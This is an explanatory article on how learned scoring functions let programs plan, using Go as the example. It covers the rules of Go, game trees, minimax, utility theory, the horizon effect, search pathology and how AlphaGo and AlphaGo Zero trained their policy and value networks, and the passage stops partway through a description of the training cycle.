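# How a scoring function lets a learned system plan toward an outcome, explained through Go

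## Go, and the problem of choosing a move

A scoring function is a rule that assigns a number to a situation or outcome, for example by rating a player's prospects in a chess position or measuring the length of a delivery route. A system that has a scoring function and can work out where its actions would lead can search for a sequence of actions that ends in a high score, without anyone writing out that sequence beforehand. For decades programmers wrote most scoring functions by hand, but a program can also learn one from experience. The board game Go is the clearest example of a program surpassing the best human players by using a learned scoring function.

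In March 2016, AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts the match and explains how the program worked. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaZero followed that December. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), supplying only the rules of each. The leading open-source program today is KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) ranked it as the strongest publicly available Go program of its time. In July 2026, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) still called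 it the strongest in the world, in a report on its 2–1 loss to the top-ranked human, who was given a two-stone start.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which makes 361 points. Black starts, normally on an empty board. Stones never move once placed, and they leave the board only when captured. The empty points directly next to a stone, along the lines and not diagonally, are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the whole chain and removes it from the board. Capturing a lone stone takes four enemy stones in the middle of the board, where it has four liberties, but only two in the corner, where it has two.

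A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe for good. The opponent would have to fill both points to capture it, but can't fill either one first, because a stone there would have no liberty and would capture nothing while the other point stayed empty. Go players call these points eyes and call a group with two of them alive. A group that cannot get two eyes is usually dead, though its stones may stay on the board for another hundred moves.

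Captures could also repeat forever. If Black takes a single white stone and White can immediately take the capturing stone, White's capture would restore the earlier position. Go therefore bans repetition. In the version of the rule most convenient for computers, no move may recreate any earlier whole-board position. White has to play elsewhere first, preferably making a threat that Black must answer. White may then recapture, because White's move and Black's answer have added two stones to the board.

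A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its own stones on the board plus the empty points that only its stones enclose. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points, called komi. Wu gives 7.5 as the typical figure, and the half point rules out a tie. If every point on the board belongs to one side or the other, Black needs 185 of the 361 to win. If Black has only 184, White has 177 plus 7.5 and wins by half a point.

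*The game of Go*, by Tromp and Taylor, states all of this in ten short numbered rules, except the komi, which is in a comment. Japan and Korea use territory scoring, which counts enclosed empty points and captured stones, and which Tromp and Taylor describe as almost equivalent. Go programs nonetheless train with the count above, called area scoring. Wu, KataGo's author, explains why in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, written under the forum name lightvector. Under area scoring, the players can go on to capture every dead stone without changing the result, because a player who fills an enclosed point of their own replaces a counted empty point with a counted stone. Human players stop earlier and agree on which stones are dead, but a program can play on until all the dead stones are captured, and a few lines of code can then count the score.

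### States, actions and the game tree

Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, describe Go in terms that fit many other planning problems. The *state*, s, is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next. In Go that means the board, whose turn it is, and as much of the history as the repetition rule needs. Two boards can look identical and still be different states, because a recapture that is legal in one game would repeat an earlier position in the other. An *action*, a, is a legal move, passing included. A transition function f gives the state that follows:

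s′ = f(s, a)

The *outcome*, z, is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and neither player receives any reward before the game ends.

Anything a planner uses as f is called a *simulator*. It might be a set of written rules, a program or a learned model. In Go the rules are enough, and they make an unusually good simulator because they are exact, complete and free of chance. (In backgammon, f would also need the dice roll as an input.) The simulator gives the board that follows each possible reply by the opponent, but not which reply the opponent will choose. For that, a planner needs an assumption about how people or programs play, usually expressed as a *policy*, p(a|s), which assigns a probability to each available action a in a state s. A rule that makes all legal moves equally likely is a policy, although it plays terribly. A program can apply the same policy to both sides, using it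 to choose the opponent's simulated moves as well as its own.

A state's *game tree* contains all the ways play can continue from it. The present state is the root, each legal move is a branch, each reply is a branch off that branch, and the tips are finished games. In a small game like tic-tac-toe, a program can follow every branch to its end, note who won, and work back to the best move at the root. The same method would work for Go in principle, but its tree is too large to search completely.

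Silver and colleagues use estimates of about 35 legal moves a turn and 80 turns a game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Multiplying 250 by itself 150 times gives a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes, as Dean calculates, which is more than 10²⁰⁰ times the size of the tree for chess. By comparison, the observable universe has an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so there are far fewer distinct boards than nodes. But each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which still allows up to about 10¹⁷² boards.

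Looking just ten moves ahead, five by each player, means considering about 10²⁴ lines of play. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 30 million years. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster could search little more than one move further.

Go's size would matter less if the value of a good move were soon apparent. In chess, winning the queen is immediately visible and usually decisive. In Go, a stone in an empty part of the board may do nothing for a hundred moves, until a fight from the next corner reaches it and the stone decides which group lives. Visible gains can also mislead. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that three hours into training the program played greedily to capture stones, much as human beginners do, and showed a grasp of territory and influence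 only later.

This delay makes it hard to learn as well as to choose a move. A finished game gives a single result, a win or a loss, for about 150 moves. Wu calls that result noisy and points out that when a player loses mainly by misjudging one region of the board, a learning program given only the result has to guess which region it was.

### Recognising a move and looking ahead

A player can choose a move without enumerating the tree in two ways. One is to recognise what good players do in similar positions. An experienced player can glance at a corner and see the two or three moves that belong there without calculating. The other is to look ahead, which Go players call reading. The player imagines a move, the likely reply, and the answer to that, then judges the resulting position. Strong human players do both, as do all the programs named above.

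For recognition, these programs use a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes in the board as a grid of numbers, much like a small image, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and outputs an answer, such as a probability for each move. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training needs examples with a known right answer, such as a position paired with the move a strong player chose there. For each example, the training program measures the error in the network's output, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After millions of such steps, the network usually gives sensible answers even for positions that weren't in the examples. This matters because nearly every game of Go soon reaches a board that has never occurred before. Go suits this technique.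 Silver and colleagues point out that its rules work the same way everywhere on the board and depend on which points are neighbours, and image networks likewise treat all parts of a picture alike and build up from small patches.

The examples can come from human games or from *self-play*, in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Every finished game supplies positions whose eventual winner is known, and because the simulator is only code, playing more games takes only computing time. Wu reports that KataGo's main training run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors.

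Recognition is fast, but a move that usually works may fail on this board. In a ladder, for example, one player keeps threatening to capture a chain and the other keeps extending it, and the chase zigzags across the board until it hits the edge or a stone in its path. A single stone fifteen points away can reverse the result. Humans learn ladders in their first lessons because following one to its end is almost mechanical. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. The earlier AlphaGo's designers had computed the result of each ladder separately and given it to the networks as part of the input.

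Looking ahead deals with the particular board, and then the size of the tree gets in the way. The AlphaGo paper names two ways to cut the tree down. A program can reduce its breadth by following only moves to which a policy gives a fair probability. It can reduce its depth by stopping after a number of moves and putting an estimate of the outcome in place of everything below. The savings are enormous. With five candidate moves a turn instead of 250, and a stop after ten moves, there remain about ten million lines of play out of the 10²⁴ above. (The real programs do not cut so evenly, and spend far more effort on some lines than on others.)

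Silver and colleagues measured how much looking ahead adds to recognition in AlphaGo Zero. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. When the program played the move to which its network gave the highest probability, it rated 3,055. With search and five seconds of thinking time per move, it rated 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, using search, rated 3,144 when tested in the same tournament as AlphaGo Zero. Recognition alone therefore came close to the strength of a program that could beat a professional, and looking ahead added about 2,000 points. If anything, the comparison overstates the contribution of recognition, because the network learned from games in which search chose every move, so its immediate choices already reflect much earlier looking ahead.

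Both cuts carry a risk. A policy that gives the winning move a tiny probability can keep the search from trying it, and a bad estimate at the point where the search stops can make a losing line look like a winning one. The estimate is also harder to supply, because the rules of Go score only finished games. A program that stops after ten moves needs another way to score the unfinished board.

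## Outcome scores, position values and utility

To score an unfinished game, a program can use the outcome score that a player should expect from there on average, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If Black wins 60% of the games that continue from some position, Black's average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1), or 0.2. That average is the position's value, and the *value function* is the rule that gives every state its value. Silver and colleagues define it as

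vₚ(s) = E[z | s, p]

E denotes the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The formula gives the average outcome z when play starts from state s and both players choose moves by the policy p. A value v corresponds to a winning chance of (v + 1)/2. AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

A position's value depends on the policy in the formula, which is an assumption about how play will continue. Suppose Black is ahead but must soon find one difficult defensive move. Professionals playing Black might win almost every game from there, and beginners only half. The position's value is then near 1 under the professionals' policy and near 0 under the beginners' policy, and both values are correct.

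### Hand-written evaluations and training rewards

Programmers wrote formulas to estimate the value of a position long before anyone trained a network to do it. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives an example that counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so no gain of material can outweigh losing it.

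This kind of formula is an *evaluation*. Like a value function, it scores unfinished positions, but its points are not an average of any outcome score. A three-point lead does not imply any particular chance of winning. To find that chance, someone would have to collect many games with such a lead and count how many the leading player won. Shannon called the half point and the tenth his own rough estimates, and he thought that probably every chess principle had counterexamples. He also pointed out that changing the coefficients would change the program's style of play. Heavy penalties for positional weaknesses, for example, would make it a positional player.

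A *reward* is a number used in training. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a program receives rewards as it acts, and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. In AlphaGo's training, the only reward came at the end of the game and equalled the outcome score, so the total reward was the same as the outcome score. The two could differ if a programmer added a small reward for every captured stone. A program could then raise its total by capturing stones that did nothing to help it win the game.

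Rewards also differ from values in when a program uses them. Rewards shape the program's weights during training. Once the weights are fixed, the program can play a whole match without receiving any reward, because it chooses its moves using the value estimates it learned in training.

### Utility and the chance of winning

The rules of Go don't require the numbers +1 and −1. Whether other numbers would lead to different moves depends on how a player compares risky options, which is the subject of utility theory.

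The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the word *utility* a precise meaning in the 1940s. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, even when the options are gambles. They proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions. Utility in this sense describes what an agent would choose and need not measure pleasure or money.

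A player of Go who cares only about winning has just two outcomes to consider. If a move wins with probability P, its expected utility is

P × u(win) + (1 − P) × u(loss) = u(loss) + P × [u(win) − u(loss)]

The bracket is positive for anyone who prefers winning to losing, so expected utility rises whenever P rises. Maximising expected utility is then the same as maximising the probability of winning. This holds for scores of +1 and −1, for 1 and 0, and equally for 1,000 and 3. It also means that a cautious player and a bold one, if they agree about the probabilities and care only about who wins, should choose the same move. There is no room for a taste for risk when every gamble has the same two prizes. (A player who also cares about winning by more points has many more than two outcomes.)

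Chess, unlike Go with its half-point komi, has draws, so the numbers assigned to the outcomes can change which option is best. Suppose a player can force a draw at once, or play on with a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. With scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the two options are equally good, since both average zero. In a tournament that awards 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, playing on is better because it averages 1.5 points. A player who needs only a draw to take first prize should take the draw. All three players rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they choose differently because they value a draw differently relative to a win and a loss.

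If each option led to a known outcome, the choice would depend only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. A player offered a certain win or a certain draw would take the win under any of the three scales.

Once chance comes in, the only safe changes are positive linear ones, which multiply every score by the same positive number and add the same constant. Such a change is safe because it carries straight through the average: the expected value of a × u + b is a × E[u] + b, so whichever option was ahead stays ahead. To see why no other change is safe, imagine two scales that lead to the same choice in every possible gamble. Find the probability q at which the player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability q and otherwise loses. Being indifferent means that both options have the same expected utility, so

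u(draw) = u(loss) + q × [u(win) − u(loss)]

The second scale must satisfy the same equation with the same q. If q is 0.5, the draw is halfway between loss and win on both scales. By the same reasoning, every other outcome lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both scales. The scales can therefore differ only in their zero point and unit size, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Go has no outcome between winning and losing, so any two numbers work as long as the win gets the larger one.

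### The opponent's reply

Good scores for positions do not by themselves determine which move to play, because the opponent replies before the player moves again. Suppose a player can choose move A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The scores below are the player's chances of winning after each reply.

| Move | Chance after one reply | Chance after the other | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
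| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

If the opponent picks a reply by tossing a coin, the average is the right figure and A is the better move. If the opponent always finds the better reply, A is worth only 0.3 and B is worth 0.55, so the player should choose B. And if the player could make the second choice too, as in a puzzle for one person, A would lead to 0.9. The four scores are the same in every case. A score therefore selects a path only together with an assumption about who, or what, makes the next move. (In backgammon it is partly the dice, and averaging over their rolls is correct.)

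Most real opponents choose better than chance but not perfectly. If the opponent finds the better reply with probability q, A is worth 0.9 − 0.6q and B is worth 0.6 − 0.05q. The two are equal when q is 6/11, or about 0.55, so A is the better move only against an opponent who does at most slightly better than chance.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives a similar choice from chess. One move wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. Another wins a rook after almost every reply but loses the queen to a single one. A program that averages over all replies will probably choose the rook move, and a competent opponent will then take the queen. A program using *minimax* takes the pawn, because it judges each move by the reply that is worst for the player. The name refers to the player maximising a score that the opponent is trying to minimise. Minimax may pass up a trap that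 would have worked, but if the scores are right, the player will get at least the minimax score against any opponent.

Minimax is also less sensitive to the scale of the scores, because picking the highest or lowest of several numbers depends only on their order. If a programmer replaced each of the four scores above by its square root, minimax would still choose B. The averages, however, would become 0.748 for A and 0.758 for B, so the averaging program would switch from A to B. A chess evaluation measured in pawns can therefore work quite well in a minimax search as long as it puts positions in the right order. A search that takes averages, as AlphaGo's does, needs scores with meaningful distances between them, such as chances of winning.

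### Perfect play

A program can assume the best reply at every later turn, not just the next one. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22*, describe this as labelling a game tree. The program starts from the finished games, whose scores come from the rules, and works back towards the root. It labels each state with the highest score among its branches if the first player is to move, and the lowest if the second player is. Passing scores from later states to earlier ones is called *backup*, and the resulting label is the state's optimal value, v*, which is the outcome if both sides play perfectly from there.

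Silver and colleagues write the same rule more compactly by always scoring a state from the side of the player whose turn it is:

v*(s) = z, if the game is over in s

v*(s) = the maximum over moves a of −v*(f(s, a)), otherwise

Here f is the transition function. The minus sign replaces the minimum because the other player moves next, and a state worth +1 to that player is worth −1 to the player who just moved.

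In a game small enough to work through by hand, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. When no matches are left, the player to move has lost, so v*(0) = −1. With one or two matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins, so v*(1) and v*(2) are both +1. With three left, either move leaves one or two matches and the opponent wins, so v*(3) = −1. From four or five, a player can leave three and win. From six, either move leaves four or five, so the opponent can win. The pattern continues, and the losing piles are the multiples of three. A player who knows this can play perfectly from a pile of 100 without searching the game tree, starting by taking one match to leave 99.

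Shannon makes the same point with Nim, a game played with several piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. Otherwise, that player can win. Westinghouse had already exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly by this rule at the New York World's Fair.

With an exact v*, a player needs no plan and no calculation beyond trying out each legal move and looking at the value of the resulting state. If a state is worth +1 to the player, the formula guarantees at least one move to a state worth −1 to the opponent. Every reply then leads to a state worth +1 to the player, or the opponent's state would not have been worth −1. The player can therefore repeat this step each turn and stay in a winning position. Go's ban on repeated positions ensures that the game eventually ends, and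 the player wins when it does.

Go has no randomness or ties, so v*, the result under perfect play, is either +1 or −1 for every position. A 60% chance of winning can instead be an average over games between imperfect players, or it can express uncertainty about which side would win under perfect play.

Exact values would in some ways be less helpful than these estimates. In a lost position every move has the value −1, so v* does not distinguish a move that sets the opponent a difficult problem from one that gives up a large group. Shannon imagined two chess players of unlimited intellect who draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. He thought it right for his own formula to give a continuous range of scores, because in practice a player who is a queen ahead wins easily, while one who is a pawn ahead may have great difficulty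 winning.

### Searching deeper with an imperfect score

Nobody has computed v* for every position in Go or chess. Practical programs therefore combine an approximate score with a search of limited depth. A deeper search can make up for a less accurate score, and vice versa.

The simplest case is an exchange of queens in chess. When White captures Black's queen, Shannon's formula puts White nine points ahead, but Black recaptures on the next move and the lead is gone. Searching one move further corrects the misleading score without any change to the formula. Shannon concluded that a program should search until it reaches a quiet position, where no captures or checks are pending, and apply the formula only there. He also expected a program to give up its queen, despite the immediate loss of nine points, when this led to checkmate within its search depth. Later experience generally supports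 him. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that game-playing programs play better the deeper they search.

Searching deeper takes far more computation, though. Shannon calculated that each additional move and reply in chess multiplies the work by about a thousand. To look three moves ahead for each side, a machine would have to evaluate about a billion positions, which at a million a second takes over 16 minutes. In Go, with some 250 legal moves a turn, a move and a reply multiply the work by 62,500. If a program tried every move, and a better evaluation saved it from searching one further move and reply, each evaluation could take 62,500 times as long without making the whole search longer. Silver and colleagues took this approach with AlphaGo. In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had against the world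 champion Garry Kasparov. It compensated by choosing those positions better and scoring them more accurately.

Looking further ahead corrects only the errors that show up before the search stops. A program that stops at a fixed depth can delay a loss past that depth, where the search no longer detects it. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this weakness the *horizon effect*.

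*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) works through an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. The program, playing White, looks three moves ahead, counting each side's move as one, and after that checks only captures. If White retreats the bishop at once, Black attacks it with a pawn, White makes some other move, and the check for captures shows that the bishop is lost. The program keeps searching and finds that White can first push a pawn to threaten a knight. Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the three moves are used up. No capture wins the bishop at that point, so the program scores it as saved at the loss of a pawn.

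On the next turn the pawn is gone and the bishop is still in trouble, so the program may give up a rook for a bishop to gain a little more time. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, until a large lead had become a hopeless position. A Go program with the same fault could keep making pointless threats that the opponent has to answer, just to delay the capture of a doomed group.

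The effect can also produce imaginary gains. In another of Berliner's positions, a white knight would stand well on a central square, but a black pawn can drive it away immediately. A program playing White and looking five moves ahead first exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, so that the knight reaches the square on the fifth move. The search ends before the pawn's reply, and the program counts the square as won. Black can still drive the knight away on the next move, and White cannot undo the exchanges.

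Searching further moves the horizon back but does not remove it. Some programs of the time extended their preferred line by two moves to test whether its advantage would last. This exposed threats that take one move to carry out, but Berliner noted that it missed slower ones. His own program used the same rules for the main search and the final check, so that no threat could be missed because the rules differed.

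Deeper search can also make decisions worse for a reason unrelated to delayed losses. Nau (1980) proved this in *Pathology on Game Trees* for an infinite family of artificial games. At every point in these games where the choice matters, m moves keep the win and n moves lose it. The evaluation makes random errors that are independent between positions. As the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, the probability that minimax chooses correctly approaches m/(m + n), apart from some exceptional cases. This is the success rate of choosing moves at random, which is 50% when there is one good move and one bad move.

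Suppose a lost position has 250 legal moves, all of them losing, and an evaluation mistakes a losing move for a winning one 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Minimax takes the highest score, so it will usually label this lost position as won, and it will nearly always label a truly won position as won too. After one round of backup, almost every position looks like a win for the player to move, and the scores no longer separate good positions from bad ones. Nau traces the failure to such ties. The deeper the search, the more likely it is that all the available moves receive the same score, which leaves the program with no basis for choosing among them.

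Nau observed that chess and checkers do not appear to suffer from this, probably because their errors do not fit his assumption. Two Go positions that differ by one stone usually have the same winner, and an evaluation that misjudges one will often misjudge the other, so its errors across 250 sibling moves are not independent. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) summarises the conditions that *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found most harmful: many possible moves at each turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with only a few distinct scores. Go meets the first condition but hardly the second, and a value network's finely graded output avoids the third. The 2010 study did find the problem in certain parts of chess and in some variants of kalah, a game in which players move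 seeds between pits.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo's search. They generated 500 artificial games for each combination of settings and varied the search from 10 to 100,000 lines of play. When every position that offered a choice had only one correct move, more search led to worse decisions under all the settings they tried. When each of the other moves had only a 50% chance of turning a winning position into a losing one, the problem almost disappeared.

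They also proved that it can occur even when the program knows the exact value of each position it visits, if it spreads its effort too evenly over the tree. The method averages the scores it collects, and a correct move and a blunder can lead to similar mixtures of won and lost positions further down. This is the same mistake as choosing A in the two-move example, where the average hides the one reply that matters. The search usually guards against this by concentrating on the strongest replies as it identifies them.

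How much of this applies to real games is uncertain. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions and used the engine Stockfish to judge them. They estimated that in 40–50% of the positions where the choice of move mattered, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. That resembles their worst case, yet chess programs benefit from deeper search. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question open for real applications and advise users to measure whether more search improves decisions before relying on it.

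## How AlphaGo learned to score a position

Shannon could write an evaluation for chess because a queen is worth more than a pawn in nearly every position. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends mostly on whether its group will live. A formula that counted every stone would treat a large dead group as an asset. Counting only living stones would avoid this error, but working out which groups are alive often takes a long calculation.

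Writing an evaluation function by hand took a lot of work even in chess. According to Schmid, Deep Blue's function combined about 8,000 features, such as passed pawns and pairs of bishops, and its builders spent most of the time between the two matches against Kasparov designing, testing and tuning the function. Schmid calls Go a prime example of a game in which such features are hard to write. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers before AlphaGo believed that Go was too complex for a program to stop its search early and score the unfinished board.

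### Playouts and the first learned scores

Go programs avoided the problem by playing both sides from the position to the end of the game with a fast, crude policy, then counting the board. One such game is a *playout*, and the average result of many playouts estimates the position's value under that policy. If the true chance of winning is 60%, an estimate from 100 playouts will typically be off by about five percentage points, and one from 10,000 by about half a percentage point.

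Running more playouts doesn't remove errors caused by the policy. Suppose a black group lives only if Black answers a threat at one particular point, and the policy plays there one time in ten. Most playouts then end with the group dead, so the average converges on a score that is badly wrong if the players are competent. Silver and colleagues report that averaging playouts had produced superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble but only weak amateur play in Go. Search trees and better policies later raised Go programs to strong amateur level.

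Other researchers had already tried to make programs learn how to score positions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted the weights of a hand-made formula by playing against itself. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, used a neural network instead. TD stands for temporal difference, the difference between the scores of successive positions. If the network scores one position at 0.2 and the next at 0.5, training shifts the first score towards the second. Training also shifts the last position's score towards the actual result. Over many games, the results come to affect the scores of earlier and earlier positions.

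TD-Gammon's network at first received only the raw board, and Tesauro later added hand-made features to improve its play. Its search looked just two moves ahead, one by each side. Schmid calls TD-Gammon the first success for self-play and neural-network values in a large game.

Similar attempts in Go did much less well. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes two, NeuroGo and RLGO, that only reached weak amateur level. NeuroGo used a network designed around connections, territory and eyes. RLGO added up learned weights for every possible 3×3 pattern of stones. Such a sum can't easily reflect whether a group will live or die, because a pattern adds the same amount whether or not its group has two eyes elsewhere.

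### Learning moves from people, then from results

AlphaGo's designers trained its scoring function last, because they first needed a good player whose games it could describe. They began by training a policy network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. Each training step adjusted the network's weights to make the human's move more probable. On positions held back for testing, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

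In matches, AlphaGo used a network that scored 55.4% and took under 5 milliseconds per position. The version that scored 57.0% averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board and took 55 milliseconds. This slower version won 69% of games against the match network when both played without search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo's search, where speed matters.

A network that imitates people learns to predict moves, which isn't quite the same as learning to win. In the second stage, the designers made a copy of the policy network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The variety kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. The only reward was the outcome z at the end of the game. For each move a in a state s, the weights ρ changed by

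Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the move more likely. Multiplying by z makes all of the winner's moves more likely and all of the loser's moves less likely.

This rule rewards all of the winner's moves, including blunders, so a single game is poor evidence of which moves were good. But blunders occur more often in lost games than in won ones, so over 1.28 million games the rule favors good moves on balance. On a second pass through the training, the designers subtracted a value estimate from the outcome z, so that winning from an already won position changed the network little. They report that this improved performance slightly.

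After one day of training, the new policy network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained on human games. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network didn't search at all.

### Fitting a score to results

The value network has nearly the same design as the policy network, but outputs one number between −1 and +1. Training looks for weights θ that make the average of

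(z − v_θ(s))²

as small as possible, where v_θ(s) is the network's score for a state and z is the result of the game it came from. Each step shifts the score towards the result, by an amount proportional to the error.

Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose the player to move wins 60% of the games from a set of positions that the network can't tell apart. If the network gives them all the score v, its average squared error is

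0.6 × (1 − v)² + 0.4 × (−1 − v)² = (v − 0.2)² + 0.96

The squared error is smallest at v = 0.2, the average outcome. The remaining error of 0.96 comes from the unpredictability of the results, so no score can remove it. If the designers had used the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best output would have been +1, and the network would have learned to predict the more likely winner without indicating how likely the win was.

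Silver and colleagues first trained a value network on complete human games from KGS, but it failed to generalise to new positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. (The paper doesn't give the scale of these errors, so the gap is more informative than either number.) Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the data contained some 30 million positions but only 160,000 independent results. The network could therefore reduce its error by memorising who had won each game.

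For the second attempt, the designers generated more than 30 million self-play games. In each game, the human-trained policy played up to a randomly chosen turn, the next move was picked at random, and the self-play policy then played both sides to the end. The designers kept one position from each game, the one right after the random move, and paired it with the result. The network trained on this data had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer relying much on memory.

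Each position in this data was labelled only with a win or a loss. AlphaGo learned graded scores, such as 0.2, by fitting many of these results at once. Openings lead to both wins and losses, so their scores stay near 0. A late position with a settled board nearly always leads to the same result, so its score moves towards +1 or −1.

The graded scores also divide the credit for a result across the game. In a game that Black loses, the scores from Black's side might run 0, 0.1, 0.05, −0.5, −0.6, −1. The changes always add up to the final result minus the starting score, here −1, and the step from 0.05 to −0.5 accounts for more than half of that. If the scores are accurate, Black lost the game mainly at that step.

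### Whose results the score predicts

The value network estimates the result of a game in which AlphaGo's self-play policy network plays both sides without search. This is vₚ for one particular policy p, and it differs from v*, the result under perfect play. It also differs from the expected result when AlphaGo itself plays, since AlphaGo with search was much stronger than the policy network whose games supplied the data.

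Silver and colleagues write the relation as v_θ ≈ vₚ ≈ v*. Anyone can check the first approximation, between the value network's score and the policy's average result, by playing out more games with the same policy. The second, between that average and the result of perfect play, is largely an assumption. Suppose White can capture a large black group only through a sequence of twenty exact moves, and the policy network never finds it. Black will win nearly all the self-play games from that position, so the value network will correctly predict those results with a score near +1 for Black, but an opponent who knows the sequence will still win as White.

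A stronger policy should make such cases rarer. In line with this, AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on games from the self-play policy than with one trained on games from the policy that learned from human moves.

The designers also compared the value network with playouts on positions from human expert games. The network predicted the results more accurately than the fast playout policy at every stage of the game. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging playouts by the self-play policy, and it took 15,000 times less computation. That factor is roughly consistent with 100 playouts of 150 moves each, with one network evaluation per move. In effect, the value network stores the average result of playouts that would be too slow to run during a game.

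The value network was not yet good enough to replace the fast playouts. In a tournament between variants of AlphaGo, the variant that scored positions with only the value network rated 2,177 Elo, while the one that used only fast playouts rated 2,416. A version that averaged the two scores rated 2,890. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two methods complement each other, since the network estimates the outcomes of a strong player's games and the playouts give exact outcomes for a weak player's games.

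### AlphaGo Zero's training cycle

If a score is only as good as the policy that played the training games, training on games by a better player should improve it. The designers did this for the version that beat Lee Sedol, whose value network learned from fast games AlphaGo played using its search. They repeated the process several times. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely by repeating this process, without human games.

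AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the score v. Training starts from random weights and minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error from before. In the second, πₐ is the probability that the search assigns to move a, based on how many of its passes went through that move. If the search gives two moves 80% and 20%, the term is 0.50 when the network also gives them 80% and 20%, and 1.86 when the network gives them 10% and 90%. The third term penalises large weights, which discourages memorising.

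The second term replaces the crude rule that rewarded every move the winner made. The search gives the policy a target for each position, even in lost games, so the policy no longer has to learn from the final result alone.

Why should search choose better moves than the policy that guides it? With all scores taken from the side of the player to move, a position's value under a policy is a weighted average over the available moves:

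vₚ(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) × vₚ(f(s, a))

Suppose the policy plays three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they lead to scores of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The position's score is the average weighted by those probabilities, 0.10, but the second move scores 0.3. Unless all moves score the same, at least one scores above the average, and a player who picks it does better than the policy. A search that looks many moves ahead can find larger improvements.

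Once the policy has improved, the old scores are out of date because they describe the games of a weaker player. New games under the improved policy correct the scores, and more accurate scores let the search find further improvements. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) calls these alternating steps policy evaluation and policy improvement, and states that the policy improves only if the scores are accurate enough under the current policy.

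Silver and colleagues ran the cycle as follows:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 passes of the search for each move. Some added randomness makes the games differ.
2. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights.
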